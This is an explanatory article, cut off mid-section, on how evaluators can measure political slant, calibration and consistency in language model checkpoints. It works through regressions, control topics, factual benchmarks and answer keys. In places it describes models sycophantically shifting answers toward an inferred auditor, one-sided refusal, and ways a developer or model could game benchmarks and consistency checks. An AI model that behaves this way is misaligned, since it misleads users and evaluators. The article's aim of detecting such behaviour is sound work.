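Psychologists who study belief in false news have a workable way to judge which party a headline favours. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, started with 225 headlines from an earlier study. Raters in that study had assumed each headline was entirely accurate and scored how favourable it would be to Democrats versus Republicans on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped headlines near the middle of the scale, had 150 new people rate 96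 of the rest, and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the new and old ratings. They then removed a wider band around the middle, as well as headlines that many people already knew, and kept 64.

Asking raters to assume the headline is true separates who would like it from who believes it. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* instead chose headlines that one party's members rated as more accurate than the other's did. That rule suits a study of partisan belief but is worse for measuring slant. A party's members may accept an embarrassing fact about their own side, and the rule would then tag the headline as favouring the side it embarrasses.

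Taggers will disagree about which side some claims favour. If deportations rose under a Democratic president, some Democrats would welcome the news as proof of firmness and others would be ashamed of it. Evaluators could drop such claims, but a developer might have steered the model on those subjects. They could also replace the two-way tag with the average rating, which would give disputed claims little weight. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* keeps Republicans' and Democrats' ratings separate in its data. With data like these, an evaluator can calculate the slant twice, once with each party's tags. If retraining moved the slant in the same direction both times, the finding does not depend on which party's tags are right.

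A model that treats every claim alike can also appear slanted if one side has a larger share of true claims. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, began with 70 true and 70 false headlines. Of the false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans and 16 favoured Democrats; of the true ones, 31 favoured Republicans and 39 favoured Democrats. A model that gave every headline 50% would overrate the Republican headlines, of which 36% were true, and underrate the Democratic ones, of which 71% were true. Its slant would be 0.34 toward Republicans. Dobbs and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses on 64 headlines, with 16 true and 16 false for each party. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* used the same design with 80 headlines, 20 in each group.

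Balancing the set removes this artefact, but Dobbs and colleagues thought their unbalanced set resembled the news people actually encounter. A model also gets no credit on a balanced set for having learned that one side's claims are false more often. A careful evaluator would report the slant on both kinds of set.

### The regression test

Slant is a difference between two averages, and a general fault in a model's confidence can produce a nonzero slant. Suppose a model is underconfident about claims on both sides. On each side, 80% of the claims it rates at about 67% are true, and 40% of the claims it rates at about 45% are true. If three quarters of the A claims but only one quarter of the B claims get the higher rating, the model's slant is −0.09, even though it pulls every probability toward 50% by the same rule on both sides.

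A regression can separate the two faults. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about −1.1 at 25%. The statistician David Cox proposed in 1958 to check a set of probabilities by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of those probabilities, a method that *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) sets out. Adding a term for the side tag gives

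log-odds that the claim is true = α + β × (log-odds the model gave) + γ × (side tag)

where the tag is +½ for A claims and −½ for B claims. A perfectly calibrated model without slant has α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0.

According to *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026), an intercept α above 0 means the probabilities are too low on average, a slope β below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too timid. The side term γ shows whether A claims turn out true more or less often than B claims to which the model gave the same probability. If γ is negative, A claims turn out true less often, so the model favours A. This sign is the reverse of the slant's. For the timid model, the regression correctly gives a slope of 2 and a side term of 0.

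Evaluators fit the regression separately to the old and new checkpoints' probabilities for the same claims. If retraining only made the model more or less confident, the slope changes and the side term stays roughly the same. If it introduced a directional error, the side term moves away from zero. To judge whether a change could be due to chance, evaluators can repeatedly draw random samples of the claims, keeping each claim's two probabilities together, and refit both regressions.

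The test needs A claims and B claims that overlap in probability. They don't overlap in the worked example, because the model gives every A claim one probability and every B claim another. The regression then can't distinguish a slanted model from one whose probabilities carry no information, since a slope of zero and a side term of zero fit the outcomes perfectly. Fixing the slope at 1 avoids this problem. The side term is then −1.30 before retraining and +0.67 for the checkpoint with 0.52 and 0.68. This means that, for claims given the same probability, the odds of an A claim being true are about a quarter of those of a B claim in the old checkpoint and about twice those of a B claim in the new one.

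A straight line can also miss differences between the sides. For example, a model might overrate A's likely claims and underrate A's unlikely ones, leaving the side term near zero. Evaluators can let the slope differ between the sides, or compare the share of true A and B claims at each stated probability. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the second comparison for groups of people and adds up the differences, giving more weight to scores at which both groups are well represented. Opposite differences can still cancel in that total, so it helps to plot them too. A slope of 1 doesn't prove calibration either, because a model whose log-odds are all too high by the same amount also has a slope of 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent medical papers interpreted the slope as a measure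 of calibration.

The most serious threat is an answer key whose mistakes favour one side. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova studied this problem in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), using COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers had run a regression of this kind on arrest records, with race in place of the side tag, and the tool had passed. But not everyone who reoffends is arrested. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the tool would fail if 7% of the white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, regardless of which ones, and that it could fail at 4%, depending on which ones. A political answer key that wrongly marked a few percent of one side's true claims as false could likewise create a side term or hide one. The change in slant between two checkpoints is safer to use, because a mistake in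 the key affects both slants equally and cancels out.

### Control topics

A new checkpoint usually differs from the old one in many ways, some of which would change its probabilities on any subject. Evaluators can account for this by adding *control topics*, which are uncontested subjects of the same difficulty. They subtract the change in the Brier score on the control claims from the change on the contested ones. The difference is specific to politics if the two sets are equally hard. To match the sets, evaluators can, for example, choose a control set that has about the same share of true claims and on which the old checkpoint had about the same Brier score.

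| Change after retraining | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contested and control scores improve equally | A general gain in accuracy | The slant may have reversed at the same time |
| The slope changes equally on both sets and the side term does not | A general change in confidence | The old slant, if there was one, is still there |
| Only contested scores improve, and the slant shrinks | Correction of political errors | The developer may have trained on similar test claims |
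| Control scores stay the same, and the slant grows or reverses | Viewpoint steering | The answer key or the tags may favour one side |
| Both sets get worse | General damage to the model | Steering may be hidden in the wider decline |

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives an example of comparing two models by subject. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.1 and 4.6, gave probabilities on questions from a betting market. The newer version's Brier score was worse by 0.040 on politics, 0.127 on geopolitics and 0.117 on finance, but by no more than 0.006 on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. The larger declines were therefore not confined to political subjects. Chance could explain much of the pattern, since there were only 64 questions on politics, 34 on geopolitics and 14 on finance. The scores also can't show whether the added errors favoured anyone, because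 the questions weren't tagged by which side each answer favours.

A developer who knows which subjects count as controls can leave them alone while steering the model's answers on the rest, so an unchanged control score shows only that the change was targeted. Correcting real political errors would also be targeted, so an evaluator has to use the slant of the changes to distinguish correction from steering.

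### Getting probabilities from a model

All of these measures need a probability for each claim, which researchers can get in several ways. They can read the probabilities the model computes for its next word, such as "true" or "false", though companies often withhold these. They can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or ask it to state a percentage. They can also let it answer in ordinary language and convert hedges such as "probably" into numbers, using human raters' judgements of what the words mean.

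Whether retraining appears to improve calibration can depend on how confidence is measured. Cruz and colleagues asked models to use census details to estimate whether a person had a job, and compared Mixtral 8x22B before and after post-training to follow instructions. Post-training raised its calibration error from 0.21 to 0.38 when confidence was measured by next-word likelihoods, but lowered the error from 0.15 to 0.06 when the researchers asked the model for a number. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) also found that, across 23 versions of open models, instruction training generally worsened calibration measured by likelihoods or repeated sampling and improved it for stated percentages and hedges.

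Studies disagree on which method is best. Terranova and colleagues found that likelihoods were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages the worst, whereas Cruz and colleagues found that stated numbers were better calibrated in most instruction-trained models. The first study used exam questions with fixed answers, while the second used census details that leave real doubt about the person. Neither study tested political claims. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence in small open models was 25 to 60 percentage points above the likelihoods for the same questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that likelihoods explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence, so neither measure can simply be converted into the other.

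The text before a question can also affect measured calibration. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average likelihood of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text changed whether likelihoods or stated confidence looked better calibrated. They recommend publishing the full prompt, the rule for marking answers correct, and a measure of ranking alongside the calibration error.

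Models favour round numbers when they state percentages. Terranova and colleagues saw the percentages cluster on multiples of five, which can hide a shift of two or three points. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a fix for models whose likelihoods are available. When a model writes "75", it also computes the probability of every other digit in each position, and averaging over the possible digits, weighted by probability, gives a continuous number.

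Prompts about political claims should also give no hint of who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that a cue suggesting a right-leaning questioner moved models' answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, while left-leaning cues had much less effect. If the test prompt contains a right-leaning cue, retraining that only made the model less sycophantic would look like a shift to the left.

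## Factual benchmarks and the choice of answer key

A factual benchmark is a set of questions with an *answer key*, the set of answers that count as correct. When a new checkpoint scores higher than the old one, the developer may conclude that the model has become more truthful on contested topics. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The questions cover contested topics.
- The answer key is right.
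- The model did not see the questions and answers in training.
- A wrong answer costs more than no answer, so the model can't raise its score by guessing.

Three current benchmarks test short answers that a model gives from memory, without searching the web. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions that GPT-5 wrote from authoritative publications. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut an OpenAI set of 4,326 questions to 1,000 because the set had wrong answers in its key and many near-duplicates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a test of 2,104 questions that required Wikipedia to support every answer.

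Scores on AA-Omniscience are rising fast. The best model in the original paper scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48.

| | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer compared with no answer | Costs a point | Costs a little | Costs nothing |
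| Questions kept private | 90% | None | Half |
| Political questions | No political category | One topic among several | One topic among several |
| Leading score | 54 (October 2026) | 55.6% (September 2025) | 76.4% (December 2025) |

### Few contested questions

Some questions about politics have uncontested answers. SimpleQA Verified, for example, includes a question about who governed the Indian state of Assam from February to May 1949, and no political camp disputes the answer. AA-Omniscience sorts its questions into six domains, including law, health and business, but has no politics domain.

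Haas and colleagues removed questions when sources pointed to more than one answer, and Jackson and colleagues filtered out ambiguous ones. These are sensible rules for building a reliable answer key, but they also exclude many subjects on which political camps cite different sources.

An overall score can also hide a political change. If retraining changed 20 of a model's 2,104 answers on FACTS Parametric from right to wrong, all in favour of one party, its score would fall by about one point. That is within the margin of error, which is about two points for most models.

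Tests that do ask about contested subjects find many errors. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. An evaluator would still need side tags to calculate each chatbot's slant.

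### When guessing pays

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain. Suppose a right answer earns one point, no answer earns zero and a wrong answer loses p points. If the model's chance of being right is q, a guess earns q − p(1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above p/(1 + p). AA-Omniscience sets p at 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third. The main FACTS score is the share of correct answers, so p is zero and any guess can raise the score.

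SimpleQA Verified uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

Another guess raises the F1 score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6% should therefore guess whenever it is more than 28% confident. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the benchmark, calls abstention under this score "neither free nor fatal".

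The penalty for wrong answers can determine whether a model's score rises or falls. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. The Decoder adds that refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained web search. The share of claims they corrected therefore rose 14 points, from 51% to 65%. But if a chatbot gains one point for correcting a claim and loses one for repeating it, the average score per 100 claims fell from 33 to 30.

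Even a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers measures calibration only crudely. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model answers when it is more than 50% confident, but it treats 51% and 99% confidence the same, which the Brier score would not.

One-sided refusal also has little effect on a model's score. A model that declines the questions whose true answers embarrass one party loses only the points those answers would have earned, which is at most two points in a hundred if there are 20 such questions in a thousand. Evaluators can detect one-sided refusal by counting abstentions separately for each side tag.

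### Questions the model has already seen

A model that saw a benchmark in training may recite the answers without having become more accurate elsewhere. The usual defence is to keep questions private. If developers had trained on the public part of AA-Omniscience, their models should do better on it than on the private part. Artificial Analysis compared the two for 86 models and found that scores were, on average, only 0.2 points higher on the private part. That is good evidence that memorised questions did not inflate the scores.

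Keeping test questions private does not stop developers from preparing for the test. Every answer in FACTS Parametric appears in Wikipedia, so a developer can train more heavily on Wikipedia without seeing any private questions. The model would know more facts, but mostly facts of the kind the test covers. A developer that runs its own model can also record private questions when evaluators submit them.

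New questions offer better protection. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news, which could not have been in any model's training data. Many of the chatbots scored above 90% on the multiple-choice version. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks chatbots about claims just before it publishes its own articles on them. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, and some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. If the charity had asked a week later, its test would partly have measured whether the chatbots could find the published answers.

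NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots but only ten false claims. That is far too few claims to estimate a slant, even if five favoured each side.

### A disputed answer key

Mistakes in a key can move a score even on trivia. Haas and colleagues kept the same 1,073 questions but replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, and the F1 of an unchanged Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. They also found that the automatic grader, another language model, graded inconsistently when answers hedged or pushed back on the question, as chatbots' answers to contested questions often do.

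Answer keys on political topics raise a harder problem, because a critic can accept every answer and still object to the choice of questions. In August 2026 Just Facts, an American research institute, published a test of 100 multiple-choice questions meant to draw out falsehoods from the political left or right. The institute's president, James Agresti, describes the test in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026).

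| | Errors on questions targeting right-wing falsehoods | Errors on questions targeting left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6% | 25% |
| Gemini | 9% | 24% |
| Claude | 9% | 19% |
| Grok | 27% | 16% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 errors fit a test with 33 questions targeting the right and 67 targeting the left, so a single error in the smaller group changes that group's error rate by three points. The test's strengths are that Just Facts fixed its analysis plan before asking any questions, used new accounts, and published the questions, answers and sources.

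One question asks what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The keyed answer is less than 1%, based on a US Department of Agriculture figure of 0.19%, and all four chatbots got it right. A critic could accept this figure but argue that the public debate is about a different quantity, the number of families who struggle to afford food during a year. Just Facts would answer that it asked the question because politicians blur the two.

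Another question asks whether more people died in the vaccine group or the placebo group in the main trials of two Covid vaccines. The keyed answer is "about the same", because about 0.1% died in each group and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up exchange, Claude said that real-world evidence supported the vaccines' safety. Agresti counts part of that reply as a left-wing falsehood, arguing that such evidence is less reliable than randomised trials. But trials with so few deaths can't detect a modest effect on death rates in either direction, so many researchers would turn to larger observational studies. The two sides disagree about which evidence should count, and anyone writing a multiple-choice key has to choose between them.

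The questions targeting the left may also be harder, in which case even a model without any slant would show a gap. Comparing models removes much of this problem, since they all answered the same questions. Grok's error rate was 21 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's on questions targeting the right and 9 points lower on those targeting the left. Difficulty alone can't explain that pattern, although with so few questions it could be due to chance. For the same reason, the test is more useful for comparing two checkpoints than for judging one model.

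However, many of its questions were already online in a Just Facts quiz. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned Just Facts in their visible reasoning, and Grok and Claude cited it as a source. A developer could make its chatbot score well by having it consult whoever wrote the answer key.

### Keys that both sides might accept

*Official statistics* work well as an answer key when both sides accept the measure, as with the official inflation rate for a given year. They work less well when the choice of measure is itself political, as with hunger. An evaluator can then ask a separate, precisely worded question about each side's preferred measure, so that a model must answer both correctly to score well. The reliability of official figures also depends on the agency's independence, and a government can change the answer key by changing how it counts.

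On a *balanced panel*, equal numbers of people from each side judge the answers. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a Nature study of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags supporting Donald Trump or Joe Biden before the 2020 election. Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. The difference in sharing remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did.

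This answers the complaint that left-leaning fact-checkers produced the result. But the panels rated whole websites, and a reliable site can publish a false claim. Ordinary people can recognise a disreputable site more easily than they can judge whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

*Bridging methods* look for answers that people accept despite their usual disagreements. X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, is the best-known example. Its published algorithm models each user's rating of a note roughly as

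rating = μ + user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the average rating. The algorithm estimates all the other terms from the ratings. If a note is popular only with one camp, the viewpoint term accounts for its popularity and its helpfulness stays low. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness passes a threshold, which usually requires support from people who tend to disagree.

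An evaluator could apply the same formula to proposed entries in an answer key, with raters checking each answer against its evidence. The accepted entries would be hard to dismiss as partisan. However, the method would reject many of the most contested claims because the camps disagree about them, which would move the benchmark back toward uncontested trivia. It would also accept mistakes that both camps share.

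*Adversarial collaboration*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, handles such claims better. Each side would nominate claims it expects models to get wrong, and both would agree on the wording, the source and the correct answer before any model saw the questions. A side could dislike an answer as long as it accepted the evaluators' method for finding it. Just Facts instead asked five people with doctorates to review its study, and the four who replied all praised it. Reviewers chosen by opponents would have tested the study more rigorously.

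The process is slow, and each side needs representatives it trusts. The representatives will fail to agree on some claims. The evaluators should publish how many claims they dropped and which side each would have favoured, since otherwise a participant could keep a false claim out of the benchmark by refusing to agree that it is false.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

Users on X can now have a post checked by tagging either Grok or Perplexity's chatbot in a reply. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, report early findings by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that demand for this is growing in both parties and that Republicans tend to choose Grok. Use of Community Notes also fell around the time the two chatbots arrived. If chatbots are replacing the notes, one company's model is replacing a method that requires agreement across political camps.

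He and colleagues tested how much such verdicts influence people. They gave 705 Americans chatbots that used left-leaning or right-leaning news sources and had instructions to match. People came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. They also followed the chatbot when it was wrong.

A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on the sources it receives. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best combination of model and curated evidence scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the evidence. When models searched for themselves, they cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most often. Their sources were overwhelmingly credible by NewsGuard's ratings but leaned left overall. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by giving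 it the articles an evaluator used to build the answer key. Different articles could also change the model's verdicts without any retraining.

### Training for truth can shift a model's politics

Even a sound benchmark can mislead if training for truth also changes a model's opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in reward models. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use the scores in post-training to make a chatbot's highly rated answers more likely.

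Fulay and colleagues started with three sizes of an open model called Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size to prefer true statements to false ones, using four separate datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which contains questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and things in Wikipedia.
- SciQ, which contains science questions.
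- A set of 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that other language models generated.

They then used the 12 resulting models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as one supporting a right to choose abortion and one supporting a ban. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average reward, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences instead of facts, also leaned left.

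Fulay and colleagues used a keyword search and then manual checks to find political content in the training datasets, and removed it before training. Such content made up only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset.

The lean varied by topic. Adding each topic's coefficient in their regression to the overall one gives a preference for the left-leaning side of 0.23 on labour unions, 0.12 on LGBTQ+ rights and 0.11 on renewable energy. The models preferred the right-leaning side by 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. (Reward has no natural unit, so only the direction and relative size matter.)

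The left-leaning statements may have been more accurate, but that is probably not the main cause of the lean. Accuracy could explain a preference for the statement that clean energy will create jobs, but not a preference about a value judgement such as "abortion should be illegal". If accuracy were the main cause, we would also expect an especially strong lean on climate change, where many of the disputed facts are settled. The lean on climate change was close to the overall average and far weaker than the lean on unions.

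The datasets might instead contain accidental clues. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could treat the two alike. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model given only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so wording probably explains part of the result. But that model can't detect tone across a whole sentence, and tone differs in at least one published pair, where the left-leaning statement promises jobs and the right-leaning one complains of waste.

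The lean may also come from the text used in the models' first training. If careful, factual writing appears more often alongside left-leaning views in that text, training a model to reward factual writing could also make it reward those views. This would explain why a lean appeared on value questions and grew with model size, but not why it reversed on the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. A direct test would repeat the experiment with models whose first training text contained no politics. If the lean disappeared, associations in the original text would be the likely cause.

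The experiment shows that training on nonpolitical facts can shift political preferences without anyone intending it. However, the models were small by current standards, and the experiment measured reward models' preferences rather than a chatbot's answers.

### Accurate answers need not divide evenly

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the American left and right increasingly differ over basic facts. If one side's popular claims are false more often, an accurate model will contradict that side more, though some people expect it to contradict both parties equally often.

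Thilo Hagendorff, a scholar quoted by Issues & Insights, argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". He says ideals such as fairness, harm prevention and factual accuracy are closely associated with the left. But his argument combines facts with values. A company that trains a model to prevent harm has to decide what counts as harm, and a conservative could accept every fact the model states while rejecting that decision.

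Psychologists disagree about whether liberals and conservatives reason equally badly. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each compared how people judged information that suited their politics with how they judged otherwise identical information that did not. The average bias was almost the same for liberals (a correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

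Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the selection of studies favoured finding equal bias. They added that people can reasonably doubt evidence that conflicts with what they already know, so a difference in judgement need not be bias. Ditto and colleagues replied that the studies covered central political issues, gave both sides similar opportunities to show bias, and were among the least open to the second objection.

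Even if Ditto and colleagues are right that both sides are equally willing to believe flattering claims, one side can still encounter and repeat more falsehoods, because politicians and media may not supply both sides with equal numbers of them. Mosleh and colleagues' findings point to a difference in what people shared, which also appeared in data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

One can reasonably object that people may share links to false claims without believing them, and that the most popular falsehoods of one period may not represent those of the next. Also, if universities, fact-checkers and major newspapers share a political lean, their mistakes may favour the same side. A model that relies on them would repeat their mistakes, and an answer key built from the same sources would count those errors as correct.

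An evaluator can compare two checkpoints without settling this dispute. A model can contradict one party far more often than the other and still have zero slant, as long as its stated probabilities match the outcomes on both sides. Requiring it to contradict both parties equally often would make it less accurate.

### Scepticism without knowledge

A model can also contradict one side more because it is biased against that side, regardless of the facts. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) offer a way to look for this. They took 38 political claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide in which parties state their own positions, so the parties supplied the answer key. They tested GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time, and two smaller models on four parties, from Die Linke on the left to the AfD on the far right.

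They first asked directly whether a party held a position, wording the question once so that the right answer was yes and once so that it was no. They asked the model each version three times, so the number of correct answers out of six roughly measured its knowledge. They then asked loaded questions that assumed something false. One asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, though the party supports such controls. A good answer would correct the mistake or admit that the model didn't know.

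GPT-4o rejected the falsehood in 38.1% of its answers and accepted it in 41.4%; the rest were unclear. It usually rejected falsehoods more often when its direct answers showed knowledge of the party's real position. For the AfD, however, it tended to reject them even when those answers showed little knowledge. In a quarter of those cases, it rejected the falsehood all three times.

Such scepticism suggests bias because a model with no information on whether a claim is true has no factual basis for being more sceptical when the claim is about one party rather than another. If only the party's name differs, the name is probably causing the scepticism. The scepticism could be justified if false claims about one party really are more common and the model has learned that pattern. An evaluator would then need to show that the model's extra scepticism matched the real difference in how often the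 claims are false.

The result does not establish hostility to the AfD, because rejecting a false account of a party's position protects that party from misrepresentation. When GPT-4o had good knowledge of the answers, it rejected falsehoods about Die Linke nearly as often as those about the AfD (52% and 57%), so it may be more cautious about controversial parties, a possibility Lachenmaier and colleagues raise. They also counted "I don't know" answers as rejections, so some of the apparent scepticism may be uncertainty.

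On their direct questions, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. If the correct answer in a benchmark is yes for most of one side's claims and no for most of the other's, a model that tends to say yes will look politically slanted. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about every claim in two forms, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no.

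The loaded questions in the analysis all contained falsehoods, so a model that rejected every claim about the AfD would have received full marks. A developer could pass the test by training a model to reject any claim about one party. To detect this, evaluators can add loaded questions that assume true claims. An accurate model will accept those claims, while a model that reacts to the party's name will reject them too.

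## Logical consistency between a model's stated beliefs

A *consistency probe* compares a model's answers to related questions with each other instead of with the truth, so it can be used even on questions where political opponents may never agree on the correct answers. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a state's unemployment will rise next year and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it will not. These add up to 120%, so we know at least one is wrong before we know whether unemployment rose.

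### How related beliefs constrain one another

A claim and its negation must have probabilities that sum to 1, because exactly one of them is true. A conjunction, "A and B", can't be more likely than either of its parts. Its probability also has a lower limit. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.7, the conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 0.3 more than 1.

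Conditional probabilities add another constraint:

probability of A × probability of B if A happens = probability of A and B

A model that gives a 40% chance that Congress will raise the minimum wage, and a 50% chance that unemployment will rise if Congress does so, should give a 20% chance that both will happen.

Value questions allow only a looser consistency check. A model that endorses a right to abortion shouldn't also endorse a ban, but no rule determines how strongly it should hold either view.

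### Turning an inconsistency into a price

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr showed in 2023 that GPT-4 broke simple logical rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to ten checks, all measured in the same unit, which is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities.

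They treat each probability as a price in a betting market. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p if the claim proves true, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it proves false. Negative amounts are losses.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The trader lowers the first price to about 0.45 and the second to about 0.55, so that they sum to 1. If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.106 on the first market and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count a profit at or above that level as a failed check.

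The profit depends on more than the size of the gap. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.10 less than 1, but they yield a profit of about 0.06 because the same gap matters more near certainty.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without written-out reasoning. They built sets of related questions from 242 questions on forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

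| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase (two wordings of one question) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation for conditional probability is the only one in the study above 0.9. The negation check is the easiest to explain, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. With so few forecasters, any one of these correlations could be far from its true value.

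Some of the relationship also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a standard academic exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. A correlation across different models also can't show that retraining one model to be more consistent made it more accurate.

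### Forcing a model to be consistent

A less quoted experiment in the same paper comes closer to that comparison. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini each question together with a related one, then replaced its answer with the adjusted price the trader would have set. They repeated the adjustment up to four times, each round starting from the results of the last.

Adjusting for negation cut negation failures on the news questions from 43% to 9%, but failures of the conjunction check rose from 20% to 65%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Adjusting for paraphrase cut paraphrase failures from 27% to 3% and improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement, across all the versions they tried, in forecasts or in the checks they had not adjusted for.

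Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The second answer implies 0.4 for the claim, so the adjustment to make the answers consistent settles on about 0.45. If the claim is true, this moves the forecast away from the truth. Whether the adjustment improves the forecast depends on which original answer was better, and the inconsistency doesn't show which one was.

This experiment changed the answers after the model had given them, so training a model to be consistent might work differently. Such training would also create a loophole, because a model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and conjunction. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That makes the conditional check a better choice for an evaluator, and it was also the best predictor of accuracy.

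### Inverted pairs

Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench around a signed version of the negation check. Each of its 60 main scenarios describes an uncertain situation, such as a student preparing for an exam. The model estimates the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. The score for such an *inverted pair* is

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

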